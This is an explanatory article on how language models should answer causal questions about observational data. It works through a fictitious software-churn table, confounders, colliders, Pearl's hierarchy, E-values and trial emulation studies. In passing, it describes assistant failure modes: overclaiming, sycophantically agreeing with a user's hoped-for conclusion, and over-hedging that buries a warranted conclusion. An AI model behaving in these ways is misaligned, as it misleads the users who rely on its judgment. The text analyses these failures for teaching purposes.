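# How language models should answer causal questions about observational data

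## What a causal question asks, and why observational data can mislead

A causal question asks how an outcome would change if something else were different: whether a drug lowers blood pressure, say, or whether a price rise drives buyers away. People put many such questions to language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they often bring figures along, from a survey, a company's records or a published study. Suppose a manager at a software company writes: "Customers who use our new feature leave less often. Does the feature keep them?" The manager attaches a table of last year's customers. (The figures are fictitious and keep the arithmetic easy.)

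| | Users of the feature | Users who left | Non-users | Non-users who left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 2,000 | 5% | 1,000 | 6% |
| Small firms | 1,000 | 24% | 6,000 | 25% |
| All customers | 3,000 | 11.3% | 7,000 | 22.3% |

The gap between users and non-users is 11 percentage points over all customers, but only one point among large firms and one point among small firms. So the manager is right that users leave less often, though the feature may have little to do with it.

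The table holds observational data, meaning records of what happened when nobody assigned the supposed cause at random. Customers used the feature or ignored it for their own reasons. The 11-point gap is an association, a statistical relation between two variables, whatever produces it. The manager wants to know the causal effect, which is how departures would change if feature use were set to a different value. Each customer has two possible outcomes, one with the feature and one without, and the company sees only one of them. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026), an introduction for medical researchers, describes the central task as estimating the missing outcome from other cases. That works when the groups are alike in everything else that affects the outcome.

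### Firm size as a confounder

In the manager's data, two thirds of the users are large firms, compared with one seventh of the non-users. Large firms seldom leave, whether or not they use the feature. If size also makes a firm more likely to adopt the feature, then size is a confounder, a common cause of the supposed cause and the outcome that creates or distorts the association between them.

The different mix of large and small firms is enough to produce ten of the eleven points in the gap. If the feature did nothing and users left at the same rates as non-users, 6% of large firms and 25% of small ones would leave. Since two thirds of users are large firms, 12.3% of users would leave overall, ten points below the non-users' 22.3%.

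The usual remedy is adjustment, which means comparing cases that are alike on chosen variables and then averaging over those variables. The averaging is trivial here, since the gap is one point in both kinds of firm and any set of weights gives one point. (A general formula covers tables where the gaps differ.)

Data on more customers would not have made the manager's comparison fair. Bashir and colleagues open with a study in which people who own more bookshelves have less gum disease. The finding holds up year after year in large, representative samples, but it doesn't show that buying bookshelves would reduce gum disease, because income and education affect both. More data reduces sampling error but not doubt about whether the comparison is fair, and Bashir and colleagues keep these two kinds of uncertainty apart. In the manager's table, the 95% confidence interval around the 11-point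 gap extends only about a point and a half either way, yet the gap is a misleading estimate of the feature's effect. The adjusted gap, averaged over all customers, is a better estimate, but its interval runs from roughly one point against the feature to three points in its favor, so the feature may have no effect.

That doubt remains after adjusting for size. An enthusiastic administrator may make a firm more likely both to try new features and to renew its contract, and an analyst can't adjust for enthusiasm that nobody recorded. The analyst can, however, use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong such an unmeasured confounder would have to be to overturn the result.

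If users in the table instead left at 7% among large firms and 26% among small ones, one point more than non-users in each case, 13.3% of all users would leave, against 22.3% of non-users. The feature would look protective overall but harmful in every subgroup. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by the statistician Edward Simpson, and it is the extreme case of what happened in the original table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives a real example from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when the share of known cases that ended in death was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group.

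The encyclopedia entry uses the term "amalgamation paradox" for cases where the overall gap exceeds the gap in every subgroup, even if the sign stays the same, as in the manager's table. This pattern deserves at least as much attention as the reversal, because it includes every reversal and other cases too. In one set of simulations that the entry cites, a randomly generated table had at most a 3% chance of showing a reversal, though analysts can divide real data into subgroups in many ways. An assistant that checked only for a change of sign would find nothing wrong with the manager's 11-point gap.

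Comparing within subgroups can also mislead. A mediator is a variable through which the cause acts on the outcome, and adjusting for one removes part of the effect the analyst set out to measure. Suppose the table had the same numbers, but its rows were "staff log in often" and "staff log in rarely", measured after the feature came out. Suppose also that the feature keeps customers by bringing their staff back every day. Then, if nothing else confounds the comparison, the 11-point gap is the effect, and the one-point gap leaves out most of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that statistics alone cannot distinguish a confounder from a mediator. Doing so requires knowing which variables affect which.

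### Who gets into the records

Differences between the groups can make observational data misleading, and so can the way cases entered the data.

Suppose two unrelated diseases each affect 10% of a population of 1,000 people, and a hospital admits everyone who has either. Of the 100 people with the first disease, 10 also have the second, and another 90 people have only the second, so the hospital has 190 patients. Only 10% of the patients with the first disease have the second, but all of the patients without the first have it, since otherwise they would not be in the hospital. In the hospital's records, the first disease would therefore appear to protect against the second.

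Admission to the hospital is a collider, a variable influenced by two others. Restricting the data by a collider, or adjusting for it, can create an association between the variables that influence it. The resulting distortion is a selection effect because it arises from which cases entered the data. Joseph Berkson described the problem for hospital patients in 1946. *Healthcare utilization is a collider* (Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues, 2023) gives a less extreme example with 10,000 imaginary patients, whose risk of rheumatoid arthritis is the same with or without gout (a risk ratio of 1.0). Among the 1,427 patients who attend the rheumatology clinic, the ratio drops to 0.11, as though gout prevented nearly nine in ten cases of arthritis.

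*Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* describes this problem in studies of people who were hospitalized with COVID-19, had been tested for it or had volunteered for a large study. If a factor affects who ends up in such a sample, its associations within the sample can be inflated, weakened or reversed.

The manager's table could have the same problem. Perhaps it covers only customers who contacted the support desk, and perhaps customers contact the desk mainly because they have a question about the new feature or because they are unhappy and about to cancel. The non-users in the table would then be mostly unhappy customers, and the feature would appear to reduce cancellations even if it had no effect.

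"Control for everything you have" is therefore bad advice. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, results can be biased if the analyst fails to adjust for a confounder or conditions on a collider. Weiskopf and colleagues add that if cases were recruited based on a direct result of both the supposed cause and the outcome, no later adjustment can remove the resulting bias.

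Selection can distort the association between two variables when it depends on both of them, or on things tied to both. If a clinic took in patients only because of their arthritis, its records would greatly overstate how common arthritis is, but the odds ratio between gout and arthritis would still be correct. An assistant that objects to every unrepresentative sample will sometimes warn of a distorted association where there is none.

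### Which way the effect runs

An association can also be real and free of selection effects while the causation runs in the opposite direction from the one a reader assumes. In November 2026 the polling company Gallup published a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, a third of whom had used AI as a companion. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, according to Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, a report for the news site 404 Media. AI friends may make young people lonely, but lonely people may equally well go looking for an AI friend. The second explanation would be reverse causation, in which the supposed outcome produces the supposed cause. Gallup's researchers said that they could not tell from their findings which explanation was right, or rule out a third in which other circumstances help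 explain both the loneliness and the use of AI as a friend.

The same worry applies to the software company. A customer who has already decided to cancel has little reason to learn a new feature, so some of the non-use in the table may be a result of the decision to leave. It would help to count feature use in the first three months of the year and departures only after that. This would not be conclusive, because customers can plan to leave long before they give notice. Bashir and colleagues treat the right order in time as necessary for a causal claim but never sufficient.

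Researchers avoid reverse causation by setting the cause themselves. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States to go without AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, and blocked access to more than thirty assistants to enforce this. Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group, a small effect.

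The experiment tested how ordinary, practical AI use affects people who already have the habit. About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and a fifth had never used AI socially. The experiment therefore doesn't answer Gallup's question, because it provides little evidence about AI friendship and none about whether lonely teenagers seek it out.

The experiment also contains a mediator, time spent socializing. In an exploratory analysis, Zhao and colleagues estimated that an increase in socializing explained part of the fall in loneliness. Participants were not randomly assigned to socialize more, so this estimate depends on the same sort of assumptions as a causal conclusion drawn from the manager's table.

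Randomization protects a comparison less well once participants start dropping out. Zhao and colleagues found a larger difference in loneliness, 0.16 standard deviations, two weeks after the experiment ended. By then, 76% of the fourteen-day group answered the survey, but only 66% of the one-day group did. If loneliness affected who replied, and did so differently in the two groups, this comparison has a selection effect despite the randomization. The size of any such effect is unknown, but the possibility is a reason to put more weight on the first result than on this one.

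### Designs that support a causal claim

In a randomized trial, the company would switch the feature on for customers chosen at random, so that customers with and without it would be the same on average in firm size, enthusiasm and every other trait, recorded or not. Companies can often run such a trial, but when they can't, or when the event has already happened, researchers look for a situation that resembles random assignment.

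An instrumental variable is something that influences who uses the feature and affects departures only through that use, such as an invitation that reached some customers early through an accident of the mailing schedule. A regression discontinuity design compares cases just above and just below a cutoff that decides who gets the treatment. For example, people in Japan become eligible for cheaper dental care at 70, so researchers compare those slightly younger with those slightly older. A difference-in-differences design compares the change over time in a group that got the treatment with the change in a group that did not, assuming that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the treatment. Researchers used this design to study dental visits after Scotland, unlike other parts of the United Kingdom, introduced free dental examinations in 2006.

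The dental examples come from Bashir and colleagues, who point out that all of these designs require assumptions. Adjustment requires the analyst to have measured all the relevant confounders. The other designs replace that requirement with a different one. For example, the invitation would not be a valid instrument if it also reminded customers that the company existed, because the reminder could have kept some of them even without the feature. Bashir and colleagues therefore prefer to ask whether a method's assumptions are plausible for the question and data at hand, rather than which method is best.

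Even a well-run trial may measure a slightly different effect from the one the manager had in mind. If half the customers ignore the feature after the company switches it on, comparing the original groups gives the effect of *offering* the feature. Comparing only the customers who used it would reintroduce confounding. The effect of offering the feature is probably what matters for deciding whether to roll it out, but it isn't what matters for deciding whether to train customers to use it.

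### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), and many tests of language models use this scheme.

The first level is association, written P(y | x), which is the probability of outcome y among cases where x is observed. Pearl's example is that a shopper who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. The 11.3% in the manager's table is a probability of this kind. Association is enough if the manager only wants to predict which customers will leave next year, because non-use is a useful warning sign whether or not the feature causes customers to stay.

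The second level is intervention, written P(y | do(x)), which is the probability of y if someone sets x. An example is asking what would happen to sales if we doubled the price. Pearl argues that old sales records are not enough to answer this, because customers may react differently from the way they did when prices rose before. "Does the feature keep them?" is also a question at this level, at least if the manager is deciding whether to switch the feature on for everyone.

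The third level is the counterfactual, written P(y<sub>x</sub> | x′, y′), which is the probability that the outcome would have been y under x, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred. Suppose a customer never used the feature and cancelled in March. The counterfactual question is whether that customer would have stayed if it had used the feature. A trial gives an average over many customers, and nobody can observe what this one would have done.

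According to Pearl, information from a lower level cannot by itself answer a question at a higher one. Estimating the feature's effect from the manager's table therefore requires something the table doesn't contain, such as the assumption that firm size is the only confounder. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still presents the same three levels under the same headings of seeing, doing and imagining.

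Pearl's paper also claimed that no learning machine in operation in 2018 could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered before. That claim does not apply straightforwardly to current language models. The rule concerns what follows from data alone, and a language model can also draw on its training text. A model trained on a lot of text about software businesses can supply the assumption that large firms switch suppliers less readily, even though that assumption is not in the table.

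### Two ways to answer badly

An assistant that replies "Yes, the feature cuts departures in half" has the arithmetic right (11.3% is about half of 22.3%), but it is overclaiming, that is, stating a causal conclusion more strongly than the evidence warrants.

The opposite failure is over-hedging, which means withholding or burying a conclusion that the evidence warrants. "Correlation does not imply causation, and many factors could be involved" is true of every table of observational data, including the manager's. But it leaves out that the manager's table contains one of those factors, the mix of large and small firms, which could account for about ten of the eleven points. Avoiding the word "cause" does not solve the problem. Bashir and colleagues observe that researchers who adjust for confounders and then write only of "associations" are already trying to estimate a causal effect, and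 that not saying so makes it harder for readers to see what the analysis assumes.

Reducing either of the two failures tends to increase the other, so a test that checks for only one will reward the other. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) therefore gives models both sound and unsound causal claims at each of Pearl's levels. In the title, "sycophancy" means going along with what the user seems to want.

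The assistant usually doesn't know how the data were collected. It can infer from general knowledge that firm size might be a confounder, but not whether the sales team offered the feature to its happiest accounts first, whether the table leaves out customers who never contacted support, or when the feature launched. If the feature came out in June and the table covers the whole year, every customer who left before June counts as a non-user who left, so users will look more likely to stay even if the feature had no effect. The manager probably knows the launch date, and the assistant can ask for it.

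## Theory: what observational data can and cannot establish

Suppose the manager replies that the feature launched before the year began and that the table covers every customer. That removes two worries, but the table is still consistent with several incompatible accounts of what causes what.

### Three explanations for one correlation

We set firm size aside for now. Of the 10,000 customers, 3,000 used the feature, 1,900 left, and 340 did both. Perhaps using the feature makes customers stay. Perhaps customers first decide whether to leave, and those who plan to leave ignore the feature. Or a hidden trait, such as having an enthusiastic administrator, may make a firm both use the feature and stay. With suitable numbers, each explanation reproduces the counts exactly, and their predictions differ only once the company changes something.

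| Explanation | Departures if everyone used the feature | Feature use if a discount kept everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Use affects leaving | 11.3% | 30% |
| The decision to leave affects use | 19% | 32.8% |
| A hidden trait affects both | 19% | 30% |

Suppose the feature were switched on for everybody. If use affects leaving and nothing else connects the two, all customers would then leave at the rate of today's users. Under the other two explanations, departures would not change. The discount separates those two. If the decision to leave comes first, the discount would raise feature use to the rate among customers who stayed, and otherwise it would not. In a real business, all three explanations can hold at once.

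*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that every causal model has a counterpart that matches all of its associations but predicts a different result for some intervention. When the variables are associated, the counterpart can be a model in which a single hidden cause produces all the associations. When no variable affects any other, the counterpart can include an added effect that does not show up in the data.

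In their example of such an effect, half of all patients take a treatment and half recover, with no association between the two. These figures could arise if the treatment does nothing, but also if a quarter of the patients would recover only with the treatment and none of them got it. In the second case, treating everyone would raise recovery from a half to three quarters. So an assistant can't safely infer a lack of effect from a lack of correlation either.

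### The causal hierarchy theorem

The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues formalizes Pearl's rule that information from a lower level cannot by itself answer a question at a higher one. They treat a causal model as a set of mechanisms, each of which determines the value of one variable from other variables and chance. Knowing all the mechanisms would be enough to answer questions at all three levels. Under the theorem, for almost every model, knowing only the answers at one level leaves some question at the next level open. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models has zero probability of being an exception.

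In exceptional cases, experiments can settle every counterfactual question about what would have happened, such as when one variable simply copies another. But observational data alone can never settle every question about the effects of interventions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) restates this result as the familiar point that correlation never implies causation without assumptions.

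Like extra data, extra computing power doesn't help, as Bareinboim and colleagues point out. A more capable language model therefore can't determine the feature's effect from the manager's table alone. It can only supply better assumptions or ask for them.

Philosophers summarize this as "no causes in, no causes out", a slogan that Bareinboim and colleagues trace to Nancy Cartwright's *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* (1989). Cartwright also argues that scientists can measure causal powers, and examines the assumptions under which probabilities can be used to measure them reliably. Bareinboim and colleagues likewise say that their theorem does not make causal inference impossible.

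With three or more variables, associations can rule out some causal structures. Suppose feature use and departures were related overall but unrelated among firms of the same size. Statistically, size could then be either a common cause of both or a mediator in a chain running in either direction. These structures are equivalent, meaning they imply the same pattern of associations, so no test on the data can distinguish a confounder from a mediator. The pattern would rule out a pure collider, which would leave use and departures unrelated overall but related within size groups.

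Even this modest inference needs an assumption, usually faithfulness, which means that no two variables look unrelated by coincidence. Faithfulness fails for the treatment that would save a quarter of the patients, none of whom took it.

### What the adjustment formula requires

If an analyst is willing to assume that some recorded variable Z accounts for all the confounding, the effect of an intervention follows from the adjustment formula:

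P(Y | do(X)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(Y | X, z) P(z)

The formula is a weighted average of the outcome rates among cases with X in each group z, where each group's weight is its share of the *whole population*. The crude comparison uses the same outcome rates but weights the users' rates by the mix of firms among users and the non-users' rates by the mix among non-users.

Large firms make up 30% of the manager's customers and small firms 70%. If everyone used the feature, the formula gives 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 24% = 18.3% of customers leaving. If nobody did, it gives 0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 25% = 19.3%.

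That one-point difference is causal only under certain conditions. Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, name three: sufficient confounders, positivity and consistency. Sufficiency means that, among firms of the same size, users and non-users do not differ in any other way that affects leaving. Positivity means that each size group contains both users and non-users. Consistency means that a firm that chose the feature had the same outcome it would have had if the company had switched the feature on for it. Consistency would fail if firms that seek out the feature use it more diligently than firms that have it switched on for them. The analyst must also assume that one firm's use doesn't affect whether another firm leaves.

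When all these conditions hold, the effect is identified, which means that unlimited data of the same kind would determine it exactly. The manager can check positivity in the table but has to argue for the other conditions from knowledge of the business. Comparisons with randomized trials can indicate how often adjusted estimates are right, but not whether this one is.

The analyst does not have to measure every common cause. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, some patients have an unrecorded natural resistance to a disease. This resistance usually causes high blood pressure, and doctors give a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of the others. Yet only 25% of all patients would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 40% if nobody did.

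Adjusting for blood pressure alone recovers both of those figures, because the doctors respond to blood pressure and never see the resistance. Among the 24% of patients with high blood pressure, all survive with the drug and 70% without it. Among the remaining 76%, about 2% survive with the drug and 31% without it.

The drug therefore does harm on average, but not to the patients doctors mostly treat. An estimand is the exact quantity an analyst wants to estimate, such as the average effect in a population. An assistant that doesn't state the estimand can give a correct answer to a question the user didn't ask.

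### Controls that make the estimate worse

The adjustment formula weights each group by its present share, P(z). This works for firm size, since switching on a feature doesn't make firms larger, but not for a mediator, whose shares the feature changes. In the variant of the table where the rows record how often staff log in, the feature keeps customers by bringing staff back every day. At present 30% of customers log in often, but two thirds would if everyone had the feature. The formula's weights of 30% and 70% leave out this change. With weights of two thirds and one third, departures would be 2/3 × 5% + 1/3 × 24% = 11.3%, which recovers the full 11-point effect.

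Adjusting for a collider can bias an estimate even when the collider precedes the supposed cause. Suppose the feature has no effect. Half of the firms have a curious administrator, and exactly those firms use the feature. Independently, half of the firms are in good financial health. The healthy firms leave at a rate of 10%, and the others at 30%. Users and non-users then both leave at a rate of 20%, so the crude comparison correctly shows no effect.

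Now an analyst finds a column recording who attended the previous year's user conference, and adjusts for it. Curious administrators like conferences and healthy firms can pay for them, so 90% of firms with both traits attended, 50% of firms with one and 10% of firms with neither. Among firms that attended, 17.1% of the feature's users leave, compared with 13.3% of non-users. Among firms that did not attend, the figures are 26.7% and 22.9%. After adjustment, a useless feature therefore appears to raise the leaving rate by nearly four percentage points. This happens because non-users at the conference lacked curious administrators, so they mostly came from healthy firms, which are more likely to stay.

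An analyst following the rule "control for everything" would have included attendance, which would have seemed safe because it came first. The analyst could not detect the mistake from these figures, since the gap looks the same in both groups. An assistant that recommends a control variable should be able to explain how the variable came about and why adjusting for it helps.

### Bounds: what follows from weaker assumptions

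Even if the manager assumes nothing about why customers use the feature, the table still limits what the answer can be. In 1990 the economist Charles Manski published a method for finding such limits by filling in every missing outcome with the best possible value and then the worst. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) introduces sensitivity analysis with worst-case bounds like these.

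In the manager's table, 340 of the 3,000 people who used the feature left. Nobody knows how the 7,000 non-users would have behaved with it, so if everyone had used the feature, between 340 (3.4%) and 7,340 (73.4%) people would have left. If nobody had used it, the same reasoning gives a range of 15.6% to 45.6%. Ignoring sampling error, the feature's effect on the departure rate is between a reduction of 42.2 percentage points and an increase of 57.8.

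For a yes-or-no outcome, these no-assumption bounds are always 100 points apart and always include zero, so they can never establish the direction of an effect. The manager can narrow them by adding assumptions weaker than "size is the only confounder". If the feature never drives a customer away, it cannot increase departures. If, in addition, the firms that chose the feature would on average have been at least as loyal as the others, both if every firm had the feature and if none did, the reduction cannot exceed the crude gap of 11 points. Many managers would accept both assumptions, which together support the answer that the feature prevents between 0 and 11 departures per hundred customers.

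### E-values

One kind of sensitivity analysis produces a single number, the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (2017). The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that could account for the whole association if it linked an unmeasured confounder to both the supposed cause and the outcome. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

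For a ratio below 1, the E-value formula uses the inverse. Non-users in the manager's table leave 1.97 times as often as users, so the E-value is 1.97 + √(1.97 × 0.97), or about 3.35. A confounder associated with both non-use and leaving by risk ratios of 3.35 each could account for the whole crude association. If either ratio were below 3.35, the other would have to be above it.

The formula comes from a bound in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2015) that holds for confounders of any kind, including several at once. Let *a* be the largest ratio by which any level of the confounder is more common in the exposed group than in the unexposed group, and *b* the largest ratio by which the confounder can raise the risk of the outcome. The confounder can then shrink an observed risk ratio by a factor of at most *ab*/(*a* + *b* − 1). The E-value is the value of *a*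 and *b*, taken as equal, at which this factor equals the observed risk ratio.

Firm size is a good test of the bound because the table includes it. Small firms are 2.57 times as common among non-users as among users, and being small multiplies the risk of leaving by up to 4.8. These figures give a factor of 1.94, so adjusting for firm size could lower the ratio from 1.97 to no lower than 1.02. The actual adjustment lowers it to 1.05. The adjusted ratio has an E-value of only about 1.3. The confidence interval for the one-point gap includes no effect, so the E-value for the interval is 1, the lowest possible, which means that no further confounding is needed to make the result compatible with the feature having no effect.

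A small p-value cannot replace this calculation. VanderWeele and Ding compare two findings about breastfeeding. Its association with less childhood leukemia (a risk ratio of 0.80) has a p-value below 0.001 but an E-value of 1.8. Its association with less ovarian cancer in mothers (an odds ratio of 0.5) has a larger p-value, 0.006, but also a larger E-value, 3.4. Although the evidence for an association is stronger for leukemia, the evidence that the association is at least partly causal is arguably stronger for ovarian cancer.

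### Cornfield's argument about smoking

E-values grew out of the debate over smoking and lung cancer. In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic factor might both incline people to smoke and give them cancer. Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues replied in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959) with an argument about magnitudes.

Suppose smoking is harmless and a hidden trait causes the extra cancers among smokers. The trait can account for the largest difference in cancer rates if only people with it get cancer. Each group's cancer rate is then proportional to the share of people with the trait, so for smokers to have nine times the cancer rate of non-smokers, the trait must be nine times as common among them. If people without the trait sometimes get cancer too, the gap must be even larger. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess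 causality*, reports that the 1959 paper put the cancer rate at about nine times that of non-smokers for smokers and about 60 times for heavy smokers. Even if every heavy smoker had the trait, fewer than 2% of non-smokers could have it, and nobody could name a plausible trait that fit this pattern.

The newer bound makes Fisher's suggestion even harder to defend. For a risk ratio of 10, the E-value is 10 + √90, or about 19.5. Ding and VanderWeele apply their method to a historical study with a risk ratio of 10.73. A hidden trait with ratios of 10.73 for its associations with both smoking and lung cancer would satisfy Cornfield's condition, but smokers would still have 1.91 times the risk of nonsmokers. Both ratios would have to reach 20.95 to explain the whole association. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* gives risk ratios from 4.9 to 20.2 for the seven cohort studies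 in the 1964 report, and even the lowest has an E-value above 9.

Still, Zwahlen notes that Cornfield and colleagues could not refute every counter-argument, and that their case rested on many kinds of evidence. One critic, Joseph Berkson, had argued that the association could have come from how people entered the studies. If so, it should have faded as the studies went on, but it grew stronger. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* credits the rejection of Fisher's hypothesis mostly to trends over time. Lung cancer had become far more common within a few decades, and an inherited constitution could hardly have changed that fast. A study of identical twins in which only one twin smoked did find more lung cancer in the smokers, but not until 1996.

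### Objections to E-values

Critics object that the E-value is only a transformation of the risk ratio and contains no information about actual confounders. Sjölander and Greenland quote a warning from John Ioannidis and colleagues that dozens of modest confounders could together exceed a high E-value. They also quote Greenland's earlier, seemingly opposite complaint that a low E-value can be too pessimistic, because controlling for strong confounders such as age also removes much of the bias from unmeasured factors correlated with them.

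Sjölander and Greenland tested this on records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients, asking whether those who took certain painkillers were later more likely to receive a psychiatric diagnosis. They treated 14 recorded confounders as the complete set, so that adjusting for all of them gave the correct risk ratio, 1.15, and then left some out. With none controlled, the risk ratio was 1.24, a bias of 7%, and the E-value was 1.79. The omitted confounders had ratios of 9.93 and 261 for the two associations that are compared with the E-value. By that standard they were more than strong enough to explain away the association, but controlling for them changed it only slightly.

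The ratios are so large because each is a maximum over every combination of 14 variables, including rare combinations that contribute little to the bias. The simulation assumes that no other confounders exist, but even without that assumption, a confounder that exceeds the E-value may or may not explain an association away, depending on how common it is and how it relates to the variables already controlled.

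VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accept part of the criticism. They offer no cut-off between large and small E-values, and agree that even a large one is weak evidence if several important confounders are missing. They suggest comparing the E-value with the associations of variables the study measured, as one can with firm size.

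Reporting an E-value can also encourage complacency about confounding. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, found that only 14 of 87 papers reporting E-values concluded that confounding probably threatened any main conclusion. A language model can compute an E-value instantly, so it may be tempted to offer one when the user needs the name of a likely confounder. E-values also don't account for selection effects or measurement error, so a high one would not have fixed a table that left out half the customers.

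### Acting before the question is settled

People seldom wait for certainty before making decisions. Korteweg (1956), in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations*, thought that mathematical proof of a causal link between smoking and lung cancer would never be possible. He set two conditions for acting against smoking without it: strong indications that smoking was an important cause, and a very low probability that some other factor was the main one. Both conditions concern the evidence, but how much evidence is enough also depends on the action's drawbacks and whether it can be reversed.

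Suppose the manager thinks there is a 40% chance that the feature lowers departures by one percentage point, and a 60% chance that it does nothing. Getting all 7,000 non-users to adopt it would then save either 70 customers or none. If each customer is worth $1,000, the expected gain is 0.4 × $70,000 = $28,000. If a $2,000 reminder inside the software got them all to adopt the feature, the expected profit would be $26,000. A $50,000 training program with the same result would lose $22,000 on average. The reminder has a positive expected profit if the chance that the feature lowers departures is above about 3%, but the training program needs a chance above about 71%.

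Reversibility matters if the feature might also annoy customers into leaving. The company can withdraw a reminder, but it can't recover the money spent on training. Being able to withdraw the reminder helps only if the company would notice the harm, and small effects are hard to notice. Even a randomized trial that split the 7,000 non-users in half would have a margin of error of about two points either way, which is small enough to rule out an 11-point effect but too large to settle whether there is a one-point effect.

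An assistant with no good basis for estimating the probability can still work out the two thresholds. The manager may be unsure whether the chance is 30% or 50%, but in both cases the reminder is justified and the training is not.

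## Comparisons of observational studies with randomized trials

The manager's decision about reminders and training depends on how likely the feature is to work. Theory can't tell us that probability, but we might be able to estimate it from past studies. For some effects, researchers have both observational estimates and randomized trials, so they can check how often the two agree.

### Drug trials re-created from insurance records

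When a published observational study disagrees with a trial, the study may be biased, or it may have covered different patients, doses or time periods. Target trial emulation is meant to remove those differences. Hernán and Robins (2016), in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, treat causal inference from a large database as an attempt to imitate the randomized experiment that would answer the question. The analyst writes a protocol for that experiment, stating who is eligible, which treatments are compared, when follow-up starts and which outcome is measured, and then finds the records that fit.

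The largest single test of this approach is RCT-DUPLICATE, a project funded by the US Food and Drug Administration. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the project's emulations of 32 drug trials in three US insurance databases. The team compared patients starting one drug with patients starting another. It matched them on a propensity score, a patient's estimated chance of getting one drug rather than the other, given more than 100 recorded characteristics. It also registered each protocol before comparing outcomes between the treatment groups.

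Most results were hazard ratios, which compare how fast events such as heart attacks occur in two groups. A value below 1 favors the drug under study. The correlation between the trial and database results was 0.82. In 66% of pairs, the database estimate fell inside the trial's 95% confidence interval, and in 75%, the difference between the two estimates was small enough that it could be due to chance. The trial and database results agreed on statistical significance in 75% of pairs, including 19% that agreed only in part.

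Much of the agreement between the emulations and the trials came from adjustment. In the emulation of LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug's effect on cardiovascular disease, the unadjusted hazard ratio of 0.57 suggested a large benefit. After matching, it was 0.82, compared with 0.87 in the trial. Among the 30 emulations with a pooled result, adjustment moved the estimate toward the trial's in 21 and away from it in 8. Estimates from a raw table that a user pastes in can be expected to agree with trials less well than the project's did.

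The correlation of 0.82 is limited evidence of agreement, because it would have been perfect even if every database study had doubled the true effect on the logarithmic scale. It also depends heavily on a few extreme results, since removing one or two outlying pairs gave correlations from 0.44 to 0.86. The size of the errors is more informative. The two kinds of study differed by almost nothing on average, but an individual database estimate could differ from the trial's by a factor of nearly 1.5 in either direction.

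Some of those misses are due to the trials. Two trials called EINSTEIN, with virtually identical designs, tested the same drug against blood clots and got hazard ratios of 0.68 and 1.12, both with wide intervals. The corresponding database results were 0.75 and 0.67. The second trial and its database study count as a disagreement, although the two database results are closer to each other than the two trial results are.

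The project's analysts also knew most of the trial results in advance, which could have influenced their choices even with registered protocols. For two trials they published a prediction first, and both predictions agreed with the trial on all three measures. That is encouraging, but one trial's interval ran from 0.59 to 2.79, so almost any plausible prediction would have fallen inside it.

### Close and loose emulations

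Wang and Schneeweiss also divided their pairs into 16 where the database study could imitate the trial closely and 16 where it could not. Agreement was much better in the close group. But they drew up the criteria only after running into the difficulties, so the split could partly reflect hindsight.

A later review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026, led by a different Wang), applied the same criteria to a wider set of 106 pairs from 49 studies, including 29 pairs from RCT-DUPLICATE. The overall correlation was only 0.58, but it was again higher for the close emulations.

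| Pairs | Number | Correlation | Estimate inside the trial's 95% interval | Gap small enough to be chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCT-DUPLICATE, close | 16 | 0.93 | 88% | 88% |
| RCT-DUPLICATE, loose | 16 | 0.53 | 50% | 69% |
| 2026 review, close | 62 | 0.83 | 79% | 87% |
| 2026 review, all others | 44 | not reported | 55% | 68% |

One problem in the loose emulations was the lack of a good comparison group. If every patient in a study is starting a drug for the same condition, the two groups have similar reasons for treatment. Insurance records have no equivalent of a placebo, so the RCT-DUPLICATE team used patients starting a different drug that should not affect the outcome. In three diabetes trials, the substitute was a much cheaper class of older drugs, and the team expected richer patients to be on the newer drugs. The trials' hazard ratios were close to 1 (1.02, 0.98 and 1.00). The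 database estimates were 0.90, 0.89 and 0.81, which made the newer drugs look protective, as expected if wealth confounded the comparison.

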